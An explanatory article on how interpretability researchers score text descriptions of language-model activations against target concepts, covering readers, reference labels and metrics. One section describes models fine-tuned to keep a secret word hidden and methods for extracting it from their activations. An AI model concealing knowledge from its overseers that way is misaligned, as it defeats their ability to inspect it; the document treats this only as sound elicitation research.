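# Scoring natural-language descriptions of a model's internal representations against target concepts

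## What is being scored, and what a score can show

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, which a person cannot interpret directly. Since 2024, researchers have built methods that take an activation vector and return a short English text about it. We call such a method a reader and the text a description.

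Usually nobody knows the right description of an internal representation. But researchers can start from a concept, make a vector from it, and check whether the description generated from that vector matches the concept. Two common scores are how similar the description is to the concept, and whether it is closer to that concept than to the other candidates on a list.

### Three kinds of vector

The simplest case is an activation vector from ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". They took the vector at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Its description mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. It also mentioned a carrot, playful verse and a joke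 format, because an ordinary activation vector represents many things at once and has no single correct description.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activation vectors into parts. Its encoder converts a vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few non-zero entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE whose list had 131,000 entries, with fewer than 60 non-zero at a time. Each entry is a feature, and a feature fires on a text when its value rises above zero. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

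Every feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) gave their reader the decoder direction in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, while De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used the encoder direction in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. The concept attached to a feature is usually a label written by another language model, and these labels vary in reliability.

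A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. If h is the original activation and v the direction, the model continues with

h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where α is the steering strength, so that α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a vector that pointed from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added it at the couplet's line break. In about half of the attempts this changed the rhyme. The more usual recipe is a difference of means. For each of 334 concepts, De Schamphelaere and colleagues averaged the activations on 48 texts that express the concept, averaged them again on 48 that do not, and subtracted. Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia article titles and subtracted the average over topics from each result. Vectors of this sort are convenient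 for scoring because the researcher chose the concept before the vector existed.

A description of a direction can explain what activates it or how it affects the output, and the two may differ. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although there is no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

### How readers produce text

The earliest readers of this family use the model as it is. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) relies on a chat model's ability to repeat or summarise a message. Its prompt has a placeholder where the message should be, followed by a request to repeat the message. While the model processes this prompt, *SelfIE* replaces the state at the placeholder with the vector, and the model then continues the text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalises this method by letting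 the user choose the prompt, the position, the layer, the model that reads the vector, and a function f that transforms the vector before it is inserted. The paper applies the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, where the generated text referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander.

Such texts also reflect what the model tends to write regardless of the vector. If a vector yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have encoded only Mount Everest, and the model may have added the rest as a natural continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore take each word's probability with the vector in place and subtract its probability without it. A word that the model would have written anyway gets a value near zero.

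These methods are also sensitive to the length of the inserted vector. Pepper and colleagues keep the model frozen and train only an adapter, the function f, on pairs of vectors and labels. Their smallest useful adapter is f(h) = αh + b, where α is a single number (here a scale inside the adapter, not a steering strength) and b is a vector, for a total of 4,097 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B. The vector b accounts for about 85% of the fall in loss. Because b is the same for every input, it helps the model write in the style of a label but carries no information about the particular vector being described. In one test, the prompt was about propagating gradients back through a neural network but never used the word "backpropagation", and all five descriptions named backpropagation or automatic differentiation.

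Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. After the second layer, they add the vectors at the placeholders, each rescaled to the length of the state already there. They trained on about a million examples, which covered questions about system prompts, yes/no classification, and prediction of the text before or after the vector's position. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word, such as "tree", from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without ever saying it. An oracle's description depends on the wording of the question as well as on the vector. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list making things up and vagueness among the faults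 of current oracles. Vagueness matters for scoring because a vague answer partly fits many concepts.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the original vector, and penalises it for drifting from its initial style. The reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or true. The pair can also produce steering vectors. To make the mouse vector, the researchers changed the rabbit words in a description to mouse words, reconstructed a vector from each version and took the difference.

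Other readers write example texts instead of descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a model to write text that makes the subject model's activations point in the direction of v. The reward is the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between v and the activation at any token. They took an activation from an unfinished sentence about the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" and which appears on a state flag. Their reader produced a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. Anyone can check such a text by running it through the subject model. But the text doesn't describe the vector, so a judge (a language model that compares texts with concepts) still has to work out what the examples have in common.

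### The scoring problem

Let v be the vector, d the description that a reader returns for it, and c the target concept. The candidate pool C is a list containing c and other concepts, called distractors. When computing a score, a piece of text called the reference label stands in for c. It may be one word or a paragraph. A scoring function s(d, c) returns a number that is higher the better the description fits the concept. This number may be a grade from a judge or the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

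The first use of s is to look at the size of s(d, c). No distractor enters into it. The second is to count how many distractors score higher, which gives the rank of the target:

r = 1 + the number of c′ in C, other than c, for which s(d, c′) > s(d, c)

A rank of 1 means no distractor scored higher than the target. Recall@k is the share of vectors in a set with rank r ≤ k, and recall@1 is also called identification accuracy.

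A poorer description can get a better rank if its pool is easier, as an example with invented numbers shows. The target is backpropagation, and the description "automatic differentiation in deep learning" has a similarity of 0.80 to it. If the pool also contains automatic differentiation, at 0.90, the target has rank 2. The description "something technical" has a similarity of only 0.35 to the same target, but if the other pool members are cooking and football, both at 0.20, the target has rank 1. Ranks do have the advantage that they stay the same under any rescaling of the similarity scores that preserves their order, so they do not depend on the units an embedding model or a judge uses.

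Some tests produce a choice but no score s. De Schamphelaere and colleagues show a judge up to eight texts from a reader and have it pick one of ten concepts. This forced choice shows which concept fit best, but not by how much. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had the reader itself choose between two possible states of an object, such as might occur in a text adventure. That choice replaces the free description, leaving little to grade for similarity.

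### Scores that use no target

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sort ways of evaluating descriptions into predictive simulation, input-based tests, output-based tests, semantic similarity and human judgement. Comparing a description with a reference label is a type of semantic similarity test. Many of the other tests need no reference label because they compare the description with the model's behaviour.

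In detection scoring, a language model receives the description and a mix of texts, and must pick out the texts on which the feature fires. The score measures how well the model separates these from the rest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, uses the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts from the description alone, and researchers run them through the subject model. The score is the share of these texts on which the feature fires.

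In reconstruction scoring, a second model turns the description into a vector v̂, which researchers compare with the original vector v. They usually measure the fraction of variance explained, FVE = 1 − E‖v − v̂‖² / E‖v − v̄‖², where E is the average over many vectors and v̄ is the mean of v. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the mean.

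EleutherAI's "stop" feature shows why detection and generation scores can differ. The description "the word stop" covers every text on which the feature fires, but also many on which it does not. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow and misses the cases with "won't". Texts written by a model from the narrow description will nearly always make the feature fire, so that description scores well on generation, but detection scoring also counts the missed cases. Pepper and colleagues also report that broad labels can be useful for recognising many contexts but weak for generation, and that precise labels can show the reverse.

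Detection and generation scores both assume that a direction either fires on a text or does not. SAE features come with a threshold for firing, but one would have to be chosen for a steering vector, and a single activation from a single token has none. Reconstruction works for any vector but needs a trained reconstructor. Target-based scores need neither a threshold nor a reconstructor, but they depend on the target concept c being the right answer.

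### What a match shows

When a description scores well against its target concept and beats the distractors, the text contains information that helps identify the concept. If the reader had no other way to learn the concept, and does not produce the same text for every input, that information came from the vector. Even then, the score does not show that the description is true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description must identify a model's internal state for the state to be reconstructed from it, but need not correctly say what the state does. In the paper's example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The argument also applies to scoring against target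 concepts, because a judge with "Texas" on its list could match either phrase to it.

A description can score well on reconstruction even when almost all of its claims are implausible, at least on a small model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training texts were deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, it reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. This is probably partly because even the false texts quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 0.67, so a small part of a description can account for most of the score.

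There is some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the trend was noisy, and false claims close to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, not to whether it is true. Their interpretation also fits the finding that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

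An advantage of scoring against a concept, compared with reconstruction, is that a judge or embedding model that had no part in the reader's training has not learned any private code between verbaliser and reconstructor. However, concept scoring mostly registers the theme, which is the most reliable part of a description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. If that description were scored against "Korean history", the invented title probably wouldn't lower the score and might even raise it.

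Scores for retrieving the vector itself should be read with the same caution. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder. Its descriptions retrieved the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle from vector to text and back was working, not as proof that the descriptions were good.

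A match also does not show that the model uses the concept. Showing that requires changing the representation and observing how the output changes. In the Dallas case, as Šekrst and Geld recount, researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Scoring a description involves no such intervention, and the concept may even have come from the reader. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the computation after the vector is inserted can add information that the vector did not hold. Bauer and colleagues describe a related problem, text inversion, in which the reader recovers the surrounding text from the vector and answers from that text. A reader that recovered the riddle about the mammal rhyming with "chair" could solve it unaided and write "bear", whether or not the subject model had solved it.

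## Choosing target concepts and checking the reference labels

Scoring a description against a target concept only works if the target correctly describes what the representation encodes. Some researchers choose a concept and build the vector from it. Others train a secret into a model and try to recover it. In both cases, the researcher knows the intended answer, although the vector may also contain something else. Many others take SAE features and use labels written by a language model, which are guesses about what the features represent.

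### Concepts used to build the vector

A difference-of-means vector captures everything that differs between two sets of texts, not only the intended concept. Pepper and colleagues come close to isolating the concept because their prompts ("Tell me about [topic]") are nearly identical apart from the topic.

Longer texts are harder to match. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took their 334 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The model under study wrote the negative texts, which are the same for every concept. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as in concept. They also differ in genre, because about 30% of the negatives are code or mathematics, while the 334 concepts all belong to ordinary prose. The resulting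 vectors probably share a component that none of the labels describe.

Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counts words. It separated texts with and without the concept almost as well as the difference-of-means vectors did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.914 against 0.942. This is partly because language models leave statistical patterns in the texts they write, and partly because many AxBench concepts are little more than words. The concept names come from SAE labels on Neuronpedia, a public website about model features, and Wu and colleagues say that these labels tend to describe single tokens and miss abstractions. Errors in the labels do little harm here, since GPT-4o-mini wrote new texts to fit each label and the vector comes from those texts. But doing well on such targets mostly shows that a reader can name simple concepts.

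De Schamphelaere and colleagues checked their labels by giving the judge new texts about each concept instead of a reader's output. With eight texts, the judge picked the right concept from ten candidates 99.4% of the time. For a second set of vectors, trained to produce 119 persona behaviours, the figure was 99.2%. So the labels fit the texts, and the judge can tell the candidates apart. Steering gives some evidence on whether the vector contains the concept, which this check does not test. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) leaves xylophones out of its concept list because adding the xylophone vector did not make the model talk about them.

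### Secrets trained into a model

The best-known secrets are the hidden words of the taboo task, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each copy gives hints about one secret word without ever saying it. The words come from a list of 1,000 common nouns. A copy's secret word appears nowhere in its training conversations or the prompt, so a reader cannot copy it from there.

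Before using such a word as a target, researchers need to know that the model learned it. Cywiński and colleagues passed the hints to another language model, which guessed the word within ten attempts for 95% of the copies. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues asked each model for hints about a word of its choice. The fine-tuned models chose their secret word about as reliably as an ordinary model that had the word in its prompt.

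The 95% figure also points to a weakness. If the hints give the word away, a reader that recovers them from the activations can infer the word on its own. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by using prompts that ask for the secret directly, which the models answer without revealing it. Their oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

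The secret also belongs to the model as a whole and may not be present in every vector. In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, and such peaks often fell on tokens like "a" or "the". At other layers, a reader that doesn't mention smiling may be describing its vector correctly. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the same input through the fine-tuned and the original model and subtracted one activation from the other. The difference isolates what the fine-tuning changed, which makes the secret a more reasonable target.

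But fine-tuning also teaches the model to play a game. The grading scheme in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives five points for naming both the game and the word, and four for naming either. A description that says only "a word-guessing game" therefore gets four points out of five without any information about the word. Small, uniform training sets can also leave artificial traces in the activations that make a secret too easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues diluted their training set with ten times as many unrelated chat examples.

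The choice of words also affects the average score. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a method based on SAE features reliably recovered "flame" and "snow" but failed on most other words. With 20 words, each one counts for five percentage points of the average.

### Labels inferred from a feature's top texts

To label an SAE feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and have a language model summarise what those texts have in common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the top texts had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the remaining 45, or 11.5% of all 200, had an accurate label.

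Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on SAE labels for Llama-3.3-70B, then compared the adapters' descriptions with the labels for features outside the training set. The hit rate comes from generation scoring, and F1 measures accuracy in detection scoring, with 1 being perfect.

| Source of the description | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter (scalar affine plus low-rank) | 69.7% | 0.747 |
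| Original label plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Original label | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained *SelfIE* | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The adapter outperformed the kind of labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the noisy points it was fitted to, because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples.

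The 20-point gap between the adapter's descriptions and the original labels overstates how bad the labels are. The adapter produced six candidates per feature, and only the best from a first round of scoring went on to a second. Giving the original labels the same advantage, through paraphrases, closes about half the gap. A hit is also easy to get, since the feature's activation only has to rise above zero somewhere in the text, and even untrained *SelfIE* nearly matched the original labels. On Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter did no better than paraphrased labels (38.9% against 39.1%). So labels from one source can be much weaker targets than labels from another.

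Feature 41101, from one of the SAEs that Pepper and colleagues used, has a poor reference label. The label is "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and only 2% of the texts written from it made the feature fire. A trained adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" (the parts of a program that respond to events such as a mouse click), and 100% of the texts written from that description made it fire. If the original label were the target, the adapter's description would get partial credit at best for similarity, while a copy of the original label would get full marks.

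Ranking doesn't solve the problem, because 51 features have this same label. If all 51 are in the candidate pool, their labels get identical scores for any description. If only a strictly higher score counts against the target, all 51 can tie for rank 1. If the researcher breaks ties at random, the right feature comes first in only one case out of 51, or about 2%, even with a perfect description.

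Pepper and colleagues chose this example because it is striking. In their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, such extreme cases are rare. Every paraphrase of the label had a hit rate of zero while some adapter description had a perfect one for only 30 of 4,541 features in one set and 87 of 3,243 in another. Shared labels are common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 distinct labels. 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and "Plural nouns" alone covered 101. Someone who had to name the feature from its label could be right for at most one feature per label, so even a reader that reproduced these labels exactly would allow at most 235 of the 722 features, or 33%, to be identified.

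### How the choice of features changes the score

One response is to keep only the features with good labels. Meng and colleagues did this for *SAEVerbalizer*, a reader made by fine-tuning the later layers of a model to describe SAE decoder directions. A judge first saw up to 12 top texts per feature, rated how consistent the texts were and how specific the label was, and marked which texts the label fitted. Features that passed went through a stricter second round with up to eight texts. To qualify for training, a feature needed at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings and a label that fitted at least 87.5% of the texts. The "gold" standard required 5 out of 5 on both ratings.

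They then scored the reader by Reference Agreement, the share of features for which a judge marks the description as agreeing with the label. The two agree if they are synonymous, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or if one includes the other. This rule is lenient, since "code" would agree with any label about a particular kind of code. But the judge still rejected most descriptions from the same model without fine-tuning, which scored between 1.2% and 2.5%.

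With the same reader and the same judge, the result depended heavily on which features were in the test. An SAE with 262,000 features gave one set of scores, and a smaller SAE for the same layer, which had played no part in the reader's training, gave another:

| Features tested | 262k SAE | 65k SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random features, training standard | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| 1,000 random features, gold standard | 56.1% | 65.9% |
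| 200 features with low index numbers, gold standard | 80.5% | 56.5% |

The gain from stricter filtering, from 52.3% to 56.1%, is small enough to be sampling noise. Restricting the test to low-numbered features, which the SAE's training objective prioritizes, raised the result by 24 points on the larger SAE but lowered it by 9 on the smaller one. A single figure such as 80.5% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers selected the features.

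Some weak labels also pass the filter. Feature 14949 passed with the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest token is always the word "forever". The reader's description was "forever", which fits the evidence better than the label. Meng and colleagues therefore present Reference Agreement as a measure of consistency with the labels rather than correctness. They also used the same language model to filter the labels and to judge agreement, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both steps.

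### Wording the label

Even when the concept is certain, whoever writes the label must first choose how detailed to make it. In Pepper and colleagues' data, neither of two labels for one feature is simply the right one. The broader label, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", had an F1 of 0.86 in detection but a hit rate of zero, while the narrower one, "Windows operating system release history and timeline", had a perfect hit rate but an F1 of zero.

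When a vector is built from a contrast, its reference label should reflect that contrast. Subtracting the activations for texts about mice from those for texts about rabbits removes most of what the two animals have in common, so "small mammal" would be a poor label for the result. That label would partly suit a vector that contrasts rabbits with everything else.

One-word targets need a rule for what counts as a match. Blasi Núñez and colleagues require the whole word, so "dancer" does not count for "dance". In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), any text containing the target's letters in sequence counts, so "leafy" matches "leaf" but "foliage" does not, even though it is closer in meaning.

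Pepper and colleagues' Wikipedia set has more carefully written labels. They started with about 50,000 articles on a list of topics considered vital for an encyclopedia. For each title, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one meaning (for example, "bit" as a binary digit rather than part of a screwdriver) and wrote a prompt and five labels. One label had to be a definition of 10 to 20 words, one had to mention the field, and at least one had to begin with something other than the article's title. The labels for "Factorial" might include "factorial", "factorials in combinatorics and probability" and "the n! notation for consecutive integer products".

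Each label also had to identify the topic on its own. Under the instructions, "Heinrich Heine" and "the author of Die Lorelei" were acceptable, but "German poet and writer of the 19th century" was not, because it fits many people. The researchers ran the procedure four times and merged the results, which gave each topic between 6 and 20 different labels, averaging 16.9.

Labels from the four runs sometimes reflected different meanings of the same topic. "Left Ginza" is part of the scripture of Mandaeism, a religion of the Middle East, but some of Claude's labels described a district of Tokyo. Finally, Claude rated from 0 to 10 how certain it was that all the labels for a topic referred to the same thing. Pepper and colleagues kept topics rated 9 or 10, which reduced the set from 50,005 to 49,637. A misreading repeated in all four runs could pass this check, but it does little harm because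 the prompt that produces the vector then has the same meaning as the labels.

With several paraphrases y₁, …, yₘ for a concept, there are two main ways to compute a similarity. If E(·) is the embedding of a text, the researcher can pool the paraphrases into one document or score each separately and keep the best:

pooled: s(d, c) = cos(E(d), E(y₁, …, yₘ joined together))

separate: s(d, c) = max over j of cos(E(d), E(yⱼ))

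Pepper and colleagues pool each topic's labels into one document, with the article title followed by a bulleted list of all the labels, so that a description can match any of several wordings. A long list reads differently from a short description, however, which probably makes the similarity score hard to interpret. This matters less for ranking, where every candidate has the same format. Scoring each label separately compares texts of similar length and shows which wording matched. But taking the highest score favours concepts with more labels, because a topic with 20 labels has more chances of a close match than one with 6. Using the same number of labels for every concept fixes this. Averaging the scores also removes the advantage, but it penalises a precise description for being unlike the vaguer labels.

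The style of the labels can also favour one reader over another. Pepper and colleagues trained their adapter on labels that Claude wrote using the same instructions as for the test labels. Some of the adapter's large lead over untrained *SelfIE* in finding the right topic may therefore come from matching the style of the reference labels.

### Checks before scoring

The simplest check is for duplicate targets. Comparing the label texts finds the 51 features that share a label about code snippets, but it misses near-duplicates such as "plural nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects", which are separate labels in McCann's data. Embedding all the labels and reading the closest pairs would catch most of these. The researcher can then merge the duplicates, remove all but one, or accept any of them as correct. The Wikipedia set needs this check too, because its final filter compared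 labels only within each topic.

If a concept's name is ambiguous, the label should specify the sense used in the texts from which the vector was derived. Otherwise, a judge may reject a correct description or accept a wrong one. AxBench provides a way to test whether the vector itself distinguishes the senses. Wu and colleagues had a language model write texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. A vector for the intended concept should respond less to these than to texts about the concept.

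Overlap between training and test concepts is harder to detect. Meng and colleagues kept the training and test features of each SAE separate, but two different features can stand for the same concept. Their reader described feature 40105 as "lessons learned" and feature 111800 as "lessons", although the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.09. Comparing vectors would not reveal such a pair, so the labels need comparing as well. The test on the smaller SAE carries the same risk, because that SAE came from the same layer of the same model and many of its features may have close counterparts among the 48,000 the reader trained on. A stricter split would group features with similar labels and assign each whole group to either training or testing.

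## Measuring how similar a description is to its target

Each of five measures expresses the similarity between a description d and a reference label y as one number. Word match and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, require only the two texts. BERTScore and the cosine between sentence embeddings also require a model that turns text into vectors, and a judge's rating requires a language model that can follow a grading scheme. The example for all five uses the target "leaf", the reference label "the leaf of a tree" and the description "green foliage of a tree".

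### Word match

The simplest score is 1 if the description contains the target word and 0 if it does not. "Green foliage of a tree" gets 0 for "leaf", although most people would accept it. The outcome also depends on what counts as containing the word. The rule in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* looks for the target's letters in sequence, while Blasi Núñez and colleagues require the whole word:

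| Text in the description | Letters in sequence | Whole word |
|---|---|---|
| "leaf" | match | match |
| "leafy" | match | no match |
| "leaflet" | match | no match |
| "leaves" | no match | no match |
| "foliage" | no match | no match |

Neither rule depends on meaning. Even the plural "leaves" fails to match "leaf", because the f becomes a v. The letter rule would also accept "flagship" for "flag" and "honeymoon" for "moon".

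A list of accepted words, such as leaf, leaves and foliage, prevents most of the misses, but the score then depends on which words are on the list. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had a language model list words and phrases about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", to test whether descriptions of their word-guessing models mentioned hiding something. They advise caution with the results because the results depend on that list.

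Readers often give a different text each time they run, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues sample K descriptions of each vector, usually four. Let W be the list of accepted words, Z the set of vectors, and m(d, W) the word-match score, 1 or 0. They define two hit rates:

HR = (1 / (|Z| · K)) · Σ over z in Z and k = 1, …, K of m(dₖ(z), W)

HR_any = (1 / |Z|) · Σ over z in Z of [max over k of m(dₖ(z), W)]

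HR is the chance that a single description names the target. HR_any is the chance that at least one of K descriptions does. If exactly one of the four descriptions of every vector names the target, HR is 25% and HR_any is 100%. HR_any also rises with K, even for words unrelated to the vector. A word that appears in 5% of descriptions regardless of the input would reach an HR_any of about 19% with four independent samples, since 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

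The autoencoders that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested often wrote "book", and less often "song", for every word-guessing model, which explains the high hit rates of the models with those secret words. The number of vectors can also mislead. At token positions before the user's prompt, a model's activations are the same for every prompt, so 20 prompts yield 20 copies of one vector, and hit rates are near 0% or 100%.

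Word match can also serve as a training reward. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. On seven word-guessing models not used in this training, the share of descriptions containing the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the autoencoder had not just learned to list nouns. But the descriptions lost some other correct content, as vocabulary about concealment became rarer by 9 percentage points on average.

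### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries and gives partial credit for shared words. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of that sequence, and |d| and |y| are the numbers of words in the description and the label, then precision is P = L/|d|, recall is R = L/|y|, and

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

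where β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1 this simplifies to 2L / (|d| + |y|).

The description "green foliage of a tree" and the label "the leaf of a tree" have five words each and share three, "of a tree", so the score is 6/10, or 0.6. The wrong description "the bark of a tree" shares four words with the label and scores 0.8. "Not the leaf of a tree" shares all five and scores 10/11, or 0.91. Most of the shared words in these examples carry the least information about the concept.

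A description's length has a large effect on its ROUGE-L score when the label is short. If the label is a single word and a description of n words contains it, ROUGE-L is 2/(n + 1). A correct five-word description scores 0.33, and a correct 100-word description scores 0.02. Natural language autoencoders write several sentences per vector, so ROUGE-L against a one-word label is nearly useless for them.

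Stock phrases can raise or lower the score. The oracles' answers in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* usually take the form "The secret word in the text is 'leaf'". Against the label "leaf", this correct answer scores only 0.22 because seven of its eight words are not in the label. If the label were "The secret word in the text is 'moon'", the same answer would be wrong but score 0.88.

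### BERTScore

Word-overlap scores can also rank a wrong paraphrase above a correct one. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU, the standard word-overlap score in machine translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) use this example in *BERTScore* to motivate a score that compares token embeddings instead of spelling. The embeddings come from a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa and depend on context, so "bark" gets a different vector in a sentence about trees than in one about dogs.

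BERTScore pairs every token of each text with the most similar token of the other:

R = (1/|y|) · Σ over tokens yⱼ of [max over i of cos(dᵢ, yⱼ)]

P = (1/|d|) · Σ over tokens dᵢ of [max over j of cos(dᵢ, yⱼ)]

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here |d| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in d and y. For the leaf example, suppose that identical words have a similarity of 0.95, "foliage" and "leaf" 0.90, "green" and "leaf" 0.85, and "the" and "a" 0.80. Then R = 0.91, P = 0.92 and F = 0.915. If "bark" and "leaf" have a similarity of 0.85, "the bark of a tree" gets F = 0.93. The wrong description still scores higher, because four of its five words are identical to words in the label.

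Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction that weights each token by its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w)

Common words then get little weight. If "the", "of" and "a" get a weight of zero and the remaining words count equally, the foliage description scores 0.912 and the bark description 0.900, which is the right order. The same weighting removes a stock phrase such as "references to" if every label begins with it, because those words then have an idf of zero. Stock phrases that only the reader uses get a high weight, because words absent from all the labels count as rare, so it is better to delete those phrases first.

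Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because they lie close together. PyPI's *BERTScore*, the page from which programmers download the software, explains that with RoBERTa models good and bad examples get very similar numbers, although their order is correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced baseline rescaling. For each language and embedding model, they made a million pairs of random sentences from the web and averaged the scores of the pairs. With this average as the baseline b, the rescaled score is

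F̂ = (F − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, a score of 0 means the texts are as similar as two random sentences, and 1 still means a perfect match. In an example from CERN's copy of the software's documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same texts score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, the invented 0.915 for "green foliage of a tree" becomes 0.50. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the descriptions, but comparing a raw score in one paper with a rescaled score in another is meaningless.

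Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore against human ratings of translations and image captions. For 16 systems that translate German into English, the correlation between BERTScore's F measure and human ratings was 0.999. For five systems that translate Turkish into English, it was only 0.499, compared with 0.657 for BLEU, but idf weighting raised BERTScore's correlation to 0.826. With only five systems, one or two outliers can change the correlation a lot. A more important caveat is that a translation and its reference have about the same length and are meant to convey the same meaning, unlike a paragraph about an activation and a two-word label.

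### Overlap scores for one family of readers

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports its main results as ROUGE-L and BERTScore averages. In this paper, an adapter converts an activation from one model into input for a second model, which answers a question about the original text without seeing it. Of the 1,500 test questions, 700 ask for a fact from a Wikipedia passage, 593 test comprehension (for instance, the tone of a tweet) and 207 ask for the gist. The targets are reference answers about a text, written by a language model, rather than names of concepts.

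The table shows the averages for activations from Qwen3-4B, which also wrote the answers. LatentQA is an earlier method that also trains a model to answer questions about activations.

| Reader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.327 |
| Activation oracle | 0.198 | 0.234 |
| *Patchscopes* | 0.065 | −0.190 |
| *SelfIE* | 0.064 | −0.199 |

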